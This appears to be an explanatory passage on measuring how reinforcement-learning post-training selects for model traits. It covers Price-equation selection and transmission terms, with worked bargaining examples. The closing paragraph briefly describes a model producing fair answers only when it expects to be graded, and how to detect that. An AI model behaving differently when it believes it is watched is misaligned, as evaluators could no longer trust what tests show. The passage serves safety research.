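The accounts so far rely on made-up mixtures and after-the-fact explanations, and researchers would like to measure how training changes a trait as it happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified it across reinforcement learning pipelines, and they hope that measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been qualitative.

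*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. For a trait with an average level $T$, the change in one stage of training is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

Here $s$ is an answer's score on the trait, such as 1 for an even split and 0 for a greedy one. The weight $\omega$ is the answer's probability after the stage divided by its probability before. The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if answers with more of the trait became more likely. The second part, called the transmission term, covers changes in the score of the same answer.

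A trait can spread this way without being rewarded directly. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's offers are even splits, the rest are greedy, and the only reward is for closing a deal. Partners accept 80 per cent of the even offers and 40 per cent of the greedy ones. If training makes each successful offer 1.25 times as likely, even splits rise from 60 to about 62 per cent of offers. If the acceptance rates are reversed, even splits fall to about 58 per cent.

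The study estimated the selection term, a covariance, by sampling answers to prompts held out from training, and compared it with a direct measurement of the change in the trait. When the score depends only on the text of the prompt and answer, the transmission term is zero. Because the average of $\omega$ is always 1, the selection term then equals the change in the trait by definition. Agreement between the estimate and the measurement therefore confirms that the sampling worked, but doesn't test any explanation of why training favoured those answers.

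The researchers also measured traits from the activity inside a network. In those cases, they trained only the layers after the measured one, which kept the transmission term at zero. Ordinary training often changes the earlier layers too, so this term could matter more in practice.

A researcher can trace a pressure to its source by relating the weights to the rewards. For a small update under the exponential formula, $\omega$ is approximately $1+(r-\bar r)/b$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, so the selection term is about $\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)/b$. If the reward has several parts, their covariances add. Suppose that in the second bargaining example a closed deal earns 1 point, an even split earns a bonus of 0.5, and $b=10$. In one update, the deal reward lowers the share of even splits by about 1 percentage point and the bonus raises it by 1.2, so the share barely changes.

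Fairness can be under pressure even when the share stays nearly constant. Once the bonus ended, the deal reward alone would start pushing the share down by about a point per update. That decline would be overwriting. It would be evidence of crowding out as well only if the copy trained with the bonus fell below a control copy trained on the deal reward alone.

Testing on held-out graded tasks would miss the displacement in the mixture example, because an even split gets the same score whether the model is sincere or expects a grade. Researchers could estimate the selection term separately on prompts with no sign of a grader. A negative value there would reveal the displacement even while scores on the training tasks were still rising.
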